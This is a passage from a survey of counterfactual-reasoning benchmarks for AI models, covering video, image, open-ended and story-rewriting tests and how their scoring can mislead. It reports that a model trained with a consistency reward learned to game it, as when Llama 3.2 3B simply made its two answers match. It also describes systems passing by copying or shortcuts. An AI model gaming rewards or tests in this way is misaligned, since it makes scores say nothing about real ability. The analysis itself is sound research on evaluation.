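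Patel and colleagues added questions that replace one object with another or put in a new one, so that the answers depend on mass. They gave each object a mass of 2 or 14 according to its appearance, so every teal aluminium cube, for example, has a mass of 2. Because there are only twelve combinations of shape, colour and texture, a system could learn every mass in training and never need to infer one from a test video. Patel and colleagues also made test sets with unfamiliar properties, including a new mass, and most models fell close to chance on these.

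On the ordinary test, their best model judged 65.5% of options correctly for removals and 67.4% for additions, but only 56.8% for replacements. A text-only model judged 50.5% of replacement options correctly, yet it got 17.6% of whole replacement questions right, compared with 3.3% for guessing. This could happen if some options contradict each other, because a system that judges them consistently gets both right or both wrong. The LSTM showed the opposite pattern on CLEVRER, so neither per-option nor per-question accuracy is enough alone.

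*ComPhy* (2022) changes the hidden property itself, with questions about what would happen if an object were heavier or carried a different charge.

*CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) is an older dataset and the one that most clearly requires abduction. It gives a system a complete run of a scene and then a changed starting frame, with one object moved or removed, and the system has to predict where everything ends up. Masses, friction and, for block towers, the direction of gravity are the same in both runs, but a single frame does not reveal them. For every set-up, at least two combinations of these properties lead to clearly different results.

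Baradel and colleagues compared their network, CoPhyNet, with a network that saw only the changed scene and with two rules that involve no physics. The table gives the mean squared error in the objects' positions, and errors can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Towers of three blocks | Four balls | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything where the changed scene starts | 0.470 | 6.538 | 4.370 |
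| Copy what happened in the original run | 0.601 | 2.688 | 0.665 |
| Interaction Network, without the original run | 0.318 | 4.785 | 0.701 |
| CoPhyNet, with the original run | 0.294 | 1.978 | 0.173 |

In the ball and collision scenes, copying the original outcome worked better than predicting forward from the changed scene. Seeing the original outcome can help even a system that infers nothing from it, because a small change often leaves much of the outcome intact. CLEVRER-style questions need the same comparison with copying, since a system could answer many of them by reporting what happened in the video.

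CoPhyNet did much better than copying on collisions, and there is also direct evidence that it inferred hidden properties. In three-block towers, a simple classifier correctly predicted both the mass and the friction of a block from the network's internal state 65.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

It is not hard to beat people on this task, although Baradel and colleagues call CoPhyNet's accuracy superhuman. A hundred people had ten seconds per tower to click on where each block would end up. Their average error after seeing the original run was 54.5 pixels, compared with 28.3 for CoPhyNet. But predicting that no block would move gave an error of only 32.8 pixels, partly because about half the towers don't fall.

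### Real video

With real video, the answers have to come from people's judgement. For *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote multiple-choice questions about first-person clips of sports, cooking and bicycle repair. Only 89 of the 793 questions are counterfactual. Each question has five options and comes in two versions. The second version rewords the wrong options and reorders all five.

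On the counterfactual questions, people scored 76.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 49.5% and GPT-4o 47.2%. These figures exaggerate the gap between people and models, because a model had to get both versions of a question right, while no person saw both. Foss and colleagues report the same human score for single and paired results. On single versions, Gemini scored 61.8%, which narrows its gap with people from about 27 points to 15. Foss and colleagues also removed questions on which the most common human answer disagreed with the answer key, and they ran Gemini with its reasoning switched off. With 89 questions, the two models' scores are too close to rank.

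To ensure the questions needed the video, Foss and colleagues deleted the roughly 39% that a text-only model, Llama 3.1 70B, got right in both versions. A different text-only model, Qwen2.5 72B, still scored 34.8% on the remaining counterfactuals, its best result on any of the five question types. Random guessing on both versions would score 4%. Foss and colleagues suggest that the two models pick up on different hints, and that annotators may have reintroduced hints when they edited the questions after the filtering.

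In a second check, people saw only the last frame of the clip. They still scored 69.2% on the counterfactual questions, 7 points less than with the whole clip, but lost 17 points on descriptive questions, which are about what happened. Many of the counterfactuals seem to depend little on the events in the clip. One is whether another ball would be available if the player lost the current one. Foss and colleagues note that this requires recognising another object in view, so it is in effect a question about what the room contains.

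The single-frame check can mislead if the only system tested is weak. The human result shows that a better reasoner can often answer the questions from one frame. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score fell from 46.1% to 28.1% with one frame, which on its own would suggest that the questions need the whole clip.

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) pairs each video with a nearly identical one for which the same question has the opposite answer. A system that ignores the video must get one of the two wrong.

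### Separating seeing from reasoning

A wrong answer about a video may come from misjudging what happened or from reasoning badly about it. Giving the model a correct description of the scene should remove the first kind of error.

Zeng and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 CLEVRER scenes. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the video and the output of vision software, including each object's outline and path. It got 9.7% of the counterfactual questions right, about the same as guessing. When the system could also build and run a simulation from this kind of information, it got 70.8%. The vision software must have been accurate enough for most of the questions, so the failure came after the vision step.

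Gemini may still have failed because it is bad at using long lists of coordinates, not because it is bad at causal reasoning. CLEVRER stores the true positions and collisions, so a designer could write them out in plain sentences and ask what *did* happen before asking the counterfactual questions. A model that answers the factual questions correctly and fails the counterfactual ones can read the description but cannot predict the altered scene.

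The agent's method corresponds to abduction, action and prediction. It adjusts the simulation until its motion matches the video, makes the change, and runs the result. Zeng and colleagues tested the first step separately by replacing their fitting method with a random search that could run the same simulator just as often. Accuracy over all question types fell from 82.8% to 43.5%. However, this kind of score measures the whole system and gives little evidence of what the language model could do without a simulator.

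Simulating a scene doesn't always give better results. On ContPhy, a benchmark that includes fluids, ropes and cloth, GPT-5.5 answered 69.5% of the counterfactual questions correctly from a few frames, while the agent that used simulation answered 63.0%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 23.2% with or without the video.

Results on other videos suggest that both kinds of error matter. In *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025), extra training in counterfactual reasoning raised Qwen3-VL 8B from 60.1% to 72.6% but Qwen2.5-VL 7B only from 8.3% to 9.3%. The paper concludes that a model needs a minimum level of video understanding before such training can help. *CaST-Bench* (2026) reports accuracy of around 30% on counterfactual questions, the hardest of its four categories. Giving models the correct chain of causes raised their scores across the benchmark by 20 to 25 points.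 The chain includes both the events and the connections between them, so the gain doesn't show which the models had been missing.

### Drawing a world with different laws

Image generators can take a version of this test by drawing the answer. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, introduced CF-World, which has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Each has three levels. For an apple coming loose from a tree, they might be:

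- **Level 1:** the apple falls under ordinary gravity.
- **Level 2:** gravity pulls to the left, and the prompt states that the apple flies off to the left.
- **Level 3:** gravity pulls to the left, and the prompt leaves the result for the generator to work out.

Two further measures compare the levels. The Prior Resistance Rate is meant to show how well a generator resists drawing the familiar picture, and the Reasoning Retention Rate how well it copes when the prompt no longer states the result. If L1, L2 and L3 are the average scores at each level, then

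PRR = L2 / √L1

RRR = L3 / √L2

These are the scores from one of the two automatic judges, Qwen3-VL:

| Generator | L1 | L2 | L3 | PRR | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
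| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

BAGEL-CoT is BAGEL with a reasoning step before it draws, and this nearly doubled its score at level 3.

The two rates are not proportions, despite their names, and a generator can get a higher PRR because it draws ordinary scenes badly. If two generators both score 0.36 at level 2, one that scores 0.64 at level 1 gets a PRR of 0.45, while one that scores 0.81 gets 0.40. Lei and colleagues treat the rates as rough summaries and rely mainly on the level scores.

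The fall in scores from level 1 to level 2 is also partly due to the marking. Under the instructions for ordinary scenes, Qwen could give high marks despite minor flaws. Under those for altered laws, it had to look for flaws and mark any ambiguity harshly, because it had been giving high scores to normal-looking pictures. A scenario also scores zero at levels 2 and 3 if the generator scored below 0.5 on its ordinary version. The fall from level 2 to level 3 is easier to interpret because both levels use the same instructions and zero-score rule.

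Even a real drop in scores at level 2 may not come from a bias toward familiar images. Lei and colleagues also tested 33 rules using simple symbols. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 on the ordinary rules and 0.52 on the altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. These two generators seem to have trouble following any stated rule. Janus-Pro-7B did clearly worse on the altered rules, scoring 0.07 compared with 0.19 on the ordinary ones.

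The other judge, Gemini 3 Pro, also wrote the scenarios and the marking questions. On a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, two human markers agreed with each other at 0.85. Gemini agreed with them at 0.71 overall but only 0.58 at level 2, while Qwen agreed with them at 0.76 overall and 0.70 at level 2. At level 2, Gemini scored Nano Banana Pro, its own image model, 0.09 higher than Qwen did, but it also scored GPT-Image-1.5 0.08 higher and Seedream 5.0 0.10 higher, so the gap is not clear evidence of favouritism.

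CF-World, like addition in base nine, tests reasoning under new rules rather than reasoning about an actual case. A test of reasoning about an actual case could give an image generator a photograph of a shelf sagging under ten books and require a picture of the same shelf holding five. The amount of sag in the photograph is evidence of the shelf's stiffness. A photograph of the same ten books on a stiffer shelf should therefore lead to a different picture, and a generator that draws a typical shelf both times would fail.

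## Scoring open-ended answers

The question "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" has more than one good answer. One might describe taxi firms that survive because ride-hailing apps never spread, and another might describe people carrying small laptops everywhere. The answer also depends on why smartphones failed to catch on, which the question leaves open. If batteries had never become good enough, laptops would have been held back too, but if governments had banned smartphones, laptops might have sold better than they did. Even if the question included the reason, nobody has equations for how phones affect dating, shopping or politics.

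An examiner can still find specific faults in an open-ended answer. If a question asks what the world would be like without smartphones, an answer in which people order taxis by app contradicts the premise. An answer that goes straight from "no smartphones" to "less loneliness" leaves out the mechanism. An answer might also reverse cause and effect, or state confidently who would have won an election when nobody could know.

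### How WhatIfBench scores an answer

*The Illusion of What If* introduces WhatIfBench, a benchmark that scores answers on faults like these. Its makers collected 611 what-if questions from sources such as Quora and an alternate-history forum. They kept 220, more than half of them after revision, and rejected those that lacked a clear premise or needed only a fact. About half of the final questions concern science and technology, and most of the others concern history and society. Each has its own rubric, a list of marking criteria. The scoring then runs as follows:

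1. The model under test answers the question in ordinary prose.
2. GPT-5.4 splits the answer into separate claims and draws a graph of how they are connected. Some of the links are causal, while others only add background or contrast.
3. GPT-5.4 looks at each causal link and decides whether the answer supports it. The process score is the percentage of links that pass.
4. GPT-5.4 gives the answer 1 to 10 points on each criterion in the rubric. The rubric score is the average, expressed as a percentage.
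5. The final score is the mean of the process score and the rubric score.

For example, an answer with 9 of its 12 causal links supported has a process score of 75%. If it averages 5.4 points per criterion, its rubric score is 54% and its final score is 64.5%.

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final | Final, with Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 65.06 |
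| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 58.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 56.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 55.97 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 53.83 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 52.40 |

The same models did much better on short-answer tests, scoring 90% to 93% on IfQA and 77% to 86% on CounterBench. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% on CounterBench, far above the roughly 50% that Clarke and colleagues measured. Their low figure therefore probably reflects how they posed the questions or read the replies more than the model's ability.

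The paper also classifies the faults in weak answers, those with a final score below 60. An answer can have several faults. The paper does not give the number of weak answers, but the second column shows a good estimate based on the percentages.

| Model | Weak answers, of 220 | Drifts from the premise | Gap in the causal chain | Chain breaks into fragments | Mechanism missing | Misses rubric requirements |
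|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 14.5% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 109 | 30.3% | 60.6% | 41.3% | 34.9% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 134 | 38.8% | 61.9% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 138 | 35.5% | 70.3% | 37.0% | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 152 | 38.8% | 59.9% | 55.3% | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 158 | 38.6% | 66.5% | 48.7% | 48.1% | 46.8% |

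Gaps in the causal chain are the most common fault for every model. The percentages cover only the weaker answers, so they understate how much the models differ. About 34 of GPT-5.5's 220 answers were weak and had a causal gap, compared with about 105 of GLM-5.1's. The fault labels come from the same scores and judge's comments as the totals, so they aren't independent evidence of what went wrong.

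### A false story with every link in place

The process score depends on whether an answer states its causal links, not on whether they are true. GPT-5.4's instructions forbid it to use outside knowledge to fill in a link that the answer leaves unstated, but they don't tell it to reject a link that is clearly stated but false.

Suppose a model answers that, without smartphones, people would have laid more landline cable, which would have warmed the soil, which would have ruined harvests and so caused a famine. Every link is explicit, so the process score should be 100%. Even if the answer earned only 2 points out of 10 on every rubric criterion, its final score would be 60, above Claude Opus 4.7's average. *The Illusion of What If* warns that the process score is not a full judgement of real-world causes. In its only test with deliberately bad answers, the answers merely restated the question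 and scored about 6. That test doesn't show how a fluent false story would score.

True links can fail for the opposite reason. A writer who puts "Smartphones never caught on. Taxi firms survived" hasn't stated that one led to the other. The score therefore depends partly on how often a writer uses words like "because". Because the score is a percentage, an answer with three safe links can also score higher than one with twenty ambitious links.

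The human checks suggest that results depend heavily on how strictly causal links are judged. Three audits of the graphs found 93% to 95% of the causal relations valid, while GPT-5.4 accepted 54% to 66% of each model's causal links on average. The auditors presumably used a looser standard, since human process scores differed from GPT-5.4's by only about 10 points on average.

### What the rubrics reward

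The paper prints one graded answer in full, to the question "What If Female US Combat Pilots in WWII?" The model predicted a modest military benefit and a much larger effect on the status of women in the armed forces. The answer received 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 points on the five criteria, for a rubric score of 50%.

The answer got the 3 because it didn't describe an earlier change in American history that would have led the military to accept women. A historian could reasonably ask for this, because the consequences may depend on how the change came about. But it is already a premise of the question that the women flew, so rewriting the earlier history is backtracking. The model was given only the question, its category and an instruction to answer carefully and directly, none of which indicated that this history would affect the score.

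Another criterion rewards comparisons with Soviet women pilots. A model can reason well about the United States without mentioning them, so the rubric score partly measures whether an answer happens to cover the topics the examiner had in mind. Showing models the list of topics before they answer would reveal how much of the score depends on this.

In *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of scholarly questions, longer answers covered more of the rubrics, up to about 2,000 words. WhatIfBench seems less sensitive to length, at least for GPT-5.5, which scored 64.6 normally, 65.2 when asked for longer answers and 65.6 when asked for shorter ones. The paper doesn't report how long these answers were. CoIn, the prompt that helped GPT-4o so much on CounterBench, raised GPT-5.5's WhatIfBench score by 1.4 points. Asking for shorter answers raised it by 1.0, so the improvement from CoIn may have little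 to do with counterfactual reasoning.

### A judge from the same company

OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4, the judge, and GPT-5.5, the top-ranked model, so the judge may be biased in GPT-5.5's favor. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100 on a medical benchmark. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), also about medical answers, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did.

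A judge model may score its own family's answers highly because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* that comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families therefore mixes bias with answer quality. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi, a weaker family, looked almost unbiased. When they instead compared different judges' scores for the same answers, all four families they tested favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

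The last column of the WhatIfBench results allows the same comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 points higher when judged by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 than by GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.2 points higher when judged by GPT-5.4. Each did slightly better with the rival company's judge, and the ranking stayed the same, so a judge's bias toward its own company's models doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead. But both judges used the same rubrics, and the paper doesn't say whether a language model helped to write them.

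Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, also found no same-family preference when models marked exam answers against rubrics. That result may not carry over to what-if questions, because most of the exam questions came with an official answer and the judges' reliability depended almost entirely on it. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference, but removing the official answer as well reduced reliability from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 means that the mark doesn't depend on who gives it. WhatIfBench has detailed criteria but no official answer. Lin did not test removing only the official answer, which would have been the closest comparison.

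### Agreement with people

GPT-5.4's scores correlate fairly well with human scores, at 0.81 for the process score, 0.88 for the rubric score and 0.83 for the final score. The corresponding correlations between human scorers are 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94. *The Illusion of What If* doesn't state how many people took part or how many answers they scored.

These figures suggest that GPT-5.4 applies the marking scheme much as people do, but they don't establish whether the scheme measures counterfactual reasoning. To test that, researchers could compare the scores with rankings of whole answers by experts who haven't seen the rubrics or graphs. They could also falsify or reverse some of the causal links in good answers and check that the scores fall. WhatIfBench ranks the six models in almost the same order as a general intelligence index does, and whether it measures anything beyond general ability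 has not been tested.

Comparing answers with real outcomes is harder. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) considers projections of an epidemic under different assumptions, such as levels of vaccine uptake. One approach is to check only the projections whose assumed uptake turned out close to actual uptake. A loose definition of "close" can make a sound projection look wrong because its assumption was off, while a strict definition may leave nothing to check. This approach can't check an answer about a world without smartphones, because no real outcome is close to that world.

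### Why word overlap fails for rewritten stories

A designer can narrow the range of good answers by supplying a text and asking for as few changes as possible. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) did this with TimeTravel, a dataset of 29,849 rewritings of five-sentence stories. In one story, Pierre decides to be a vampire for Halloween and gets a black cape. If Pierre decides to be a werewolf instead, a system has to adjust the last three sentences, perhaps by replacing the cape with a brown sweater.

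Qin and colleagues compared the systems' endings with human-written ones using standard measures of word overlap. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The researchers also asked people to rate how well each ending fit the change, on a three-point scale. All three systems below are early GPT models.

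| Source of the ending | BLEU | Respects the change, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, trained on human rewrites | 80.1 | 1.46 |
| GPT-2 medium, trained on human rewrites | 76.6 | 1.82 |
| GPT-2 medium, trained only on ordinary stories | 4.1 | 2.07 |
| People | 65.1 | 2.52 |

Two systems scored higher than people on BLEU but did much worse at the task. Across 800 endings, BLEU correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of how well an ending kept to the original plot, but at −0.18 with ratings of whether it fit the change to the story. ROUGE-L showed the same pattern.

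A good rewrite keeps most of the original words, so a system gets most of the credit by copying the original ending. *Back to the Future* (2020) found that one TimeTravel system copied the ending word for word in 84% of cases. Other systems swapped a few nouns. For example, when a story about a boy's first football game of the season was changed to one about learning the guitar, a trained model wrote that he tripped over the guitar during the song and then played "the best song of his life".

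Later researchers tried to improve the measures. *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (2021) combined BLEU with an automatic coherence score, and the combination matched human judgement better than the paper's other measures. In *DTO*, Girard and Piccardi (2026) subtract a rewrite's similarity to the original ending from its similarity to the human rewrite. This penalises copying the original ending, but a sound rewrite worded differently from both still scores low.

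One of their examples shows that overlap alone can favor a rewrite that contradicts the changed story. Julie scores the winning goal in the original story but watches from the stands in the changed one. A GPT-4o rewrite still had a teammate pass "her" the ball, then had the shot miss and the game end in a tie. It got the highest ROUGE-L of the four rewrites, 66.7, while one in which Julie cheers from the stands as her team wins got 62.7.

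### CoBe's causal criteria

*CoBe*, a benchmark from Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues at Columbia University, scores answers on causal criteria instead of word overlap. Its 2,377 scenarios average 38 words each. The researchers wrote a core set by hand, used language models to produce variations, and checked the results themselves.

In one scenario, an exceptionally high carbon content makes steel brittle, and it fractures during forging. The task is to rewrite the text as if the steel had not fractured. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the steel a suitable carbon content and a ductile structure, which counts as wrong because the fracture came later and could not affect the carbon content. In the sample answer, the steel is still brittle but survives the forging "despite this".

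A rewrite fails if it makes any one of five errors:

- It changes something that the intervention does not affect.
- It leaves something unchanged that the intervention does affect.
- It uses a connecting word that no longer fits, such as "due to" where "despite" is needed.
- It moves a quantity in the wrong direction.
- It alters a background fact that the text only implies.

The pass rate on the rewrites was 55.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro, 53.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemma 27B, a much smaller open model, came close with 48.5%. Models were more likely to change unaffected events than to miss affected ones or use the wrong connecting word.

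Models may make many of these mistakes because they read the request differently from what was intended. If someone asks for the story in which the alloy had not fractured, it is natural to imagine better steel. Changing an earlier event in this way is called backtracking, and it counts as an error in CoBe but earns credit under the WhatIfBench rubric on women pilots. Raghavan and colleagues argue that misreading is unlikely to be the cause, because models did about equally well with three different phrasings. But none of the phrasings included an instruction to keep earlier events unchanged. Adding one would be an easy way to test whether misreading is the cause.

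Some of the criteria are also open to dispute. In one text, a person going to a morning ceremony hears that parking fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. Asked to make parking plentiful, GPT-5.4 Pro had the person leave after sunrise. The judge marked this wrong because a morning ceremony requires the early start anyway, although most readers would take the parking as the reason. Another request changed the time a gymnast holds a position on the rings from four seconds to three minutes. Gemini let her finish the routine and was marked wrong because no human could do that, even though the request already assumed the impossible hold.

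The judging instructions also treat an event that should change as changed if the rewrite removes it. A system could therefore keep the sentence about the brittle steel, delete the one about the fracture, and apparently pass without saying that the alloy survived.

### How strict CoBe's judge is

Claude Opus 4.7 judges all the rewrites, including its own. It placed itself last of the three leading models, so it shows no obvious favouritism, but Raghavan and colleagues don't report scores from a different judge.

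Three experts assessed 100 rewrites by one of the models. All three agreed on only 65, and their agreement beyond chance was moderate (kappa of 0.5). The judge agreed with the majority on 77. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, it rejected a rewrite that most of the experts had accepted. From the reported figures, a majority of the experts accepted 67 of the 100 rewrites, and the judge accepted 48.

If the judge was equally strict with the leading models, their average score of about 54% would rise to roughly 70% to 76% by the experts' standard, depending on the correction method. This is a rough estimate from a small sample. Raghavan and colleagues think the judge was sometimes right and the experts wrong, for example about chemical reactions or the placement of connecting words.

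## Paired questions, step-by-step scoring and transfer to other tests

An accuracy figure counts each answer separately. If a model gets 90% of the factual questions about a set of cases right and 80% of the counterfactual ones, the share of cases where it got both right could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. Researchers can learn more by scoring related answers together, by scoring the steps that lead to an answer, or by training a model on one test and trying it on another.

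### Scoring answers in pairs

*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) compared models' overall estimates of the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency with the true values. A model can match an overall value and still get every individual case wrong. Suppose two patients took a drug and recovered, but only the first needed it to recover. If a model's answers for the two patients are reversed, its estimate of the probability of necessity is still 50%, the correct value.

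*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) therefore scores each case. The model's factual and counterfactual answers together imply that the cause was necessary, that it was not, or that necessity doesn't apply because the cause and effect did not both occur. The necessity inconsistency rate is the share of cases where this conclusion is wrong, which is 100% for the two patients.

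### Changing a question and changing it back

Scoring by pairs still requires an answer key. *Better Think Thrice* proposes a check that doesn't, called double counterfactual consistency:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It changes a condition in the question and answers the new version.
3. It undoes the change and answers again.

The model passes if its first and third answers match. Take the question "A patient's response is 2.5 times the dose. What is the response to dose 2?" and suppose the change raises the dose to 4. Five imaginary systems might answer like this:

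| System | Dose 2 | Changed to 4 | Back to 2 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates correctly | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Adds 2.5 instead of multiplying | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Adds any change in dose to its last answer | 5 | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| Ignores the changes | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Makes a slip in the last step | 5 | 10 | 4 | No |

The second system is consistent but always wrong. The paper accepts this possibility and counts it as an advantage, because the check is meant to separate causal reasoning from general accuracy. The third and fourth systems are a more serious problem because they pass despite getting the changed question wrong, while the only system that fails got it right. Grading the middle answer would fix this, but that would again require an answer key.

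None of these questions involves abduction either. The model knows the whole rule from the start, so the changed question is interventional.

In the paper's experiments, most models had higher accuracy than consistency on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions, consistency was generally higher. The paper interprets the GSM8K result as a sign of memorisation. But the consistency check also involves more work, since the model has to invent a change and then describe how to reverse it. In one of the paper's examples, Phi-4's first and third answers differed because the model had reversed its change incorrectly. The answers also have to match as text, so "0.5" and "1/2" may count as different. On CRUXEval, consistency can exceed accuracy because a repeated wrong answer passes the consistency check.

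The check can also serve as a filter, with the model starting again until its first and third answers agree. This took about four attempts on average and clearly improved most models' scores on altered GSM8K problems. On altered CRUXEval problems, it helped the Llama models and hurt the others. Models in the comparison groups gave only one answer per question, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts. A fairer comparison would let a model answer the plain question repeatedly until two answers agree.

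When the researchers used consistency as a training reward, they had to stop training early, because a model can learn that it earns the reward whenever the two answers are the same. They deliberately trained Llama 3.2 3B for longer to see what would happen. In one printed example, it treated 55 as at least 63, failed to reverse its own change, and simply made the two answers match.

### Varying known problems

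*RE-IMAGINE* gets an answer key for altered questions by turning each problem into a short program. Suppose that ducks lay 16 eggs, their owner eats 3 and bakes with 4, and the rest sell for $2 each. The program gives (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The researchers can then alter the program in several ways and run it to get the new answer:

| Change | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New values | 20 eggs, 5 eaten, 3 baked, $3 each | $36 |
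| Useless information | The owner also has 6 hens' eggs that she never sells | $18 |
| Counterfactual | "Suppose she had baked with 6 eggs instead" | $14 |
| Added condition | "If she eats more than 2 eggs, she bakes with none" | $26 |

The first two changes belong to the level the paper calls "mutate", and the last two to "imagine". GPT-4o puts the change into words and, in a second request, turns the words back into code. An item is kept only if this code gives the expected answer. A hand check still found that between 0% and 6.7% of items were invalid, depending on the type. The filter may also favour GPT-4o, since it removes wordings that GPT-4o misreads.

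Most models got about 95% of the original problems right. Changing only the values lowered accuracy by around 10 points for nearly all of them, although the method of solution stayed the same, which suggests that they had memorised some of the originals. The "imagine" changes lowered accuracy more. They add a step to the solution, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop, because average accuracy across all models was well below the seven-step originals even on "imagine" problems with three steps.

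Unfamiliarity explains some of the drop. The prompts contained eight worked examples, all ordinary GSM8K problems. When the researchers also included altered examples, most models did significantly better on the altered problems.

The CRUXEval experiments offer a cleaner comparison. The researchers either edited a function directly or showed the model the original function and asked it to imagine the same edit. Accuracy fell in both versions and was lowest in the second. The initial drop suggests memorisation, and the further drop when the edit had to be imagined shows that models have trouble carrying out a change themselves. Both versions are interventional, because the code and its input are fully visible.

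### Marking each step

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divide the task into four stages: identifying the variables, drawing the causal graph, finding what the question changes, and working out the result. At each stage, the model receives the correct answers from the earlier stages, so an early mistake can't lower a later score. The study covers 11 existing datasets of text, images, mathematics and code.

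Models drew the graph accurately, with F1 scores mostly above 90. But they already had labels showing which variable was the cause, which was the outcome, which was the mediator between them and which was a background characteristic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels nearly determine the arrows. Models were also generally good at finding the change.

Working out the result was harder. The table gives F1 scores for the new value of the mediator and for the final outcome.

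| Dataset | GPT-5, mediator | GPT-5, outcome | Llama 4 Scout, mediator | Llama 4 Scout, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS, everyday "what if" questions | 92.1 | 88.0 | 70.1 | 63.5 |
| Arithmetic in unusual bases | 87.8 | 82.7 | 59.1 | 52.4 |
| Counting objects in an image after an imagined change | 79.2 | 72.0 | 51.7 | 45.2 |
| Open-Critic, writing code | 75.3 | 69.4 | 45.8 | 39.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to follow causal chains even when they have the graph. However, the graph shows only which variables affect which others, not by how much. In the paper's example, a student from a low-income family has no tutoring, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78. With tutoring, the student would have studied 9 hours a week and scored 85, but nobody could work out either number from the graph.

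The study also leaves out abduction. Its formula for the new outcome is

Y_x′ = f_Y(x′, f_M(x′, z), z)

where x′ is the changed cause, z the background characteristic, and f_M and f_Y the rules for the mediator and the outcome. The student's actual score does not appear in it. A second low-income student who also studied 5 hours without tutoring but scored 60 would get the same prediction of 85. If an unobserved factor simply adds to or subtracts from each student's score, the better prediction for the second student is 67.

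Some of the scoring is also debatable. In one example, a marathon runner collapses and the expected mediator is "dehydration". The paper treats the answer "overexertion" as a sign of overthinking.

Yang and colleagues also tried to improve two stages of the process, using software to pick out the stated variables and prompts to encourage step-by-step reasoning about the unstated ones. In 11 of 16 comparisons, using both aids helped more than the sum of their separate gains. This would be expected if a correct answer needs every stage to succeed. If two stages each succeed 80% of the time, raising one to 90% increases the chance that both succeed by 8 percentage points, but raising both increases it by 17.

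Another way to examine the steps is to check whether a model's answers about parts of a causal path fit its answer about the whole. Suppose a drug can help only by bringing down a fever, and neither the drug nor the lower fever ever does harm. In 50% of patients, the drug decides whether the fever comes down. Independently, in 40% of patients, recovery depends on the fever coming down. The drug therefore decides whether 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of patients recover. A model that answers 50%, 40% and 30% is inconsistent, while one that answers 60%, 40% and 24% combines the parts correctly but starts from a wrong figure.

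Maasch and colleagues (2025) call this ability compositional causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 was the only model in that study whose performance did not decline as the reasoning became more complex. Such a decline can be hard to interpret, because a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all five steps of a problem right only 59% of the time, even if it understands how the steps combine.

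### Reading the reasoning trace

Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate the reasoning that models wrote out before answering. It gave scores from 1 to 5 for planning (whether the model goes through abduction, action and prediction in order) and for execution (whether it calculates correctly). Larger Qwen2.5 models calculated better but didn't plan better. The 7B model got higher planning ratings than the 32B model on three of the four kinds of program. The ratings may be unfair to models that do abduction by trying every value of the hidden input, because Vashishtha and colleagues count that method as a failure.

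The ratings also assume that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test what an answer depended on by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function, randomNum(max, min), that adds a random whole number below its first input to its second. For inputs of 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but the model said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. It made this mistake only once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which shows that the original names had misled it.

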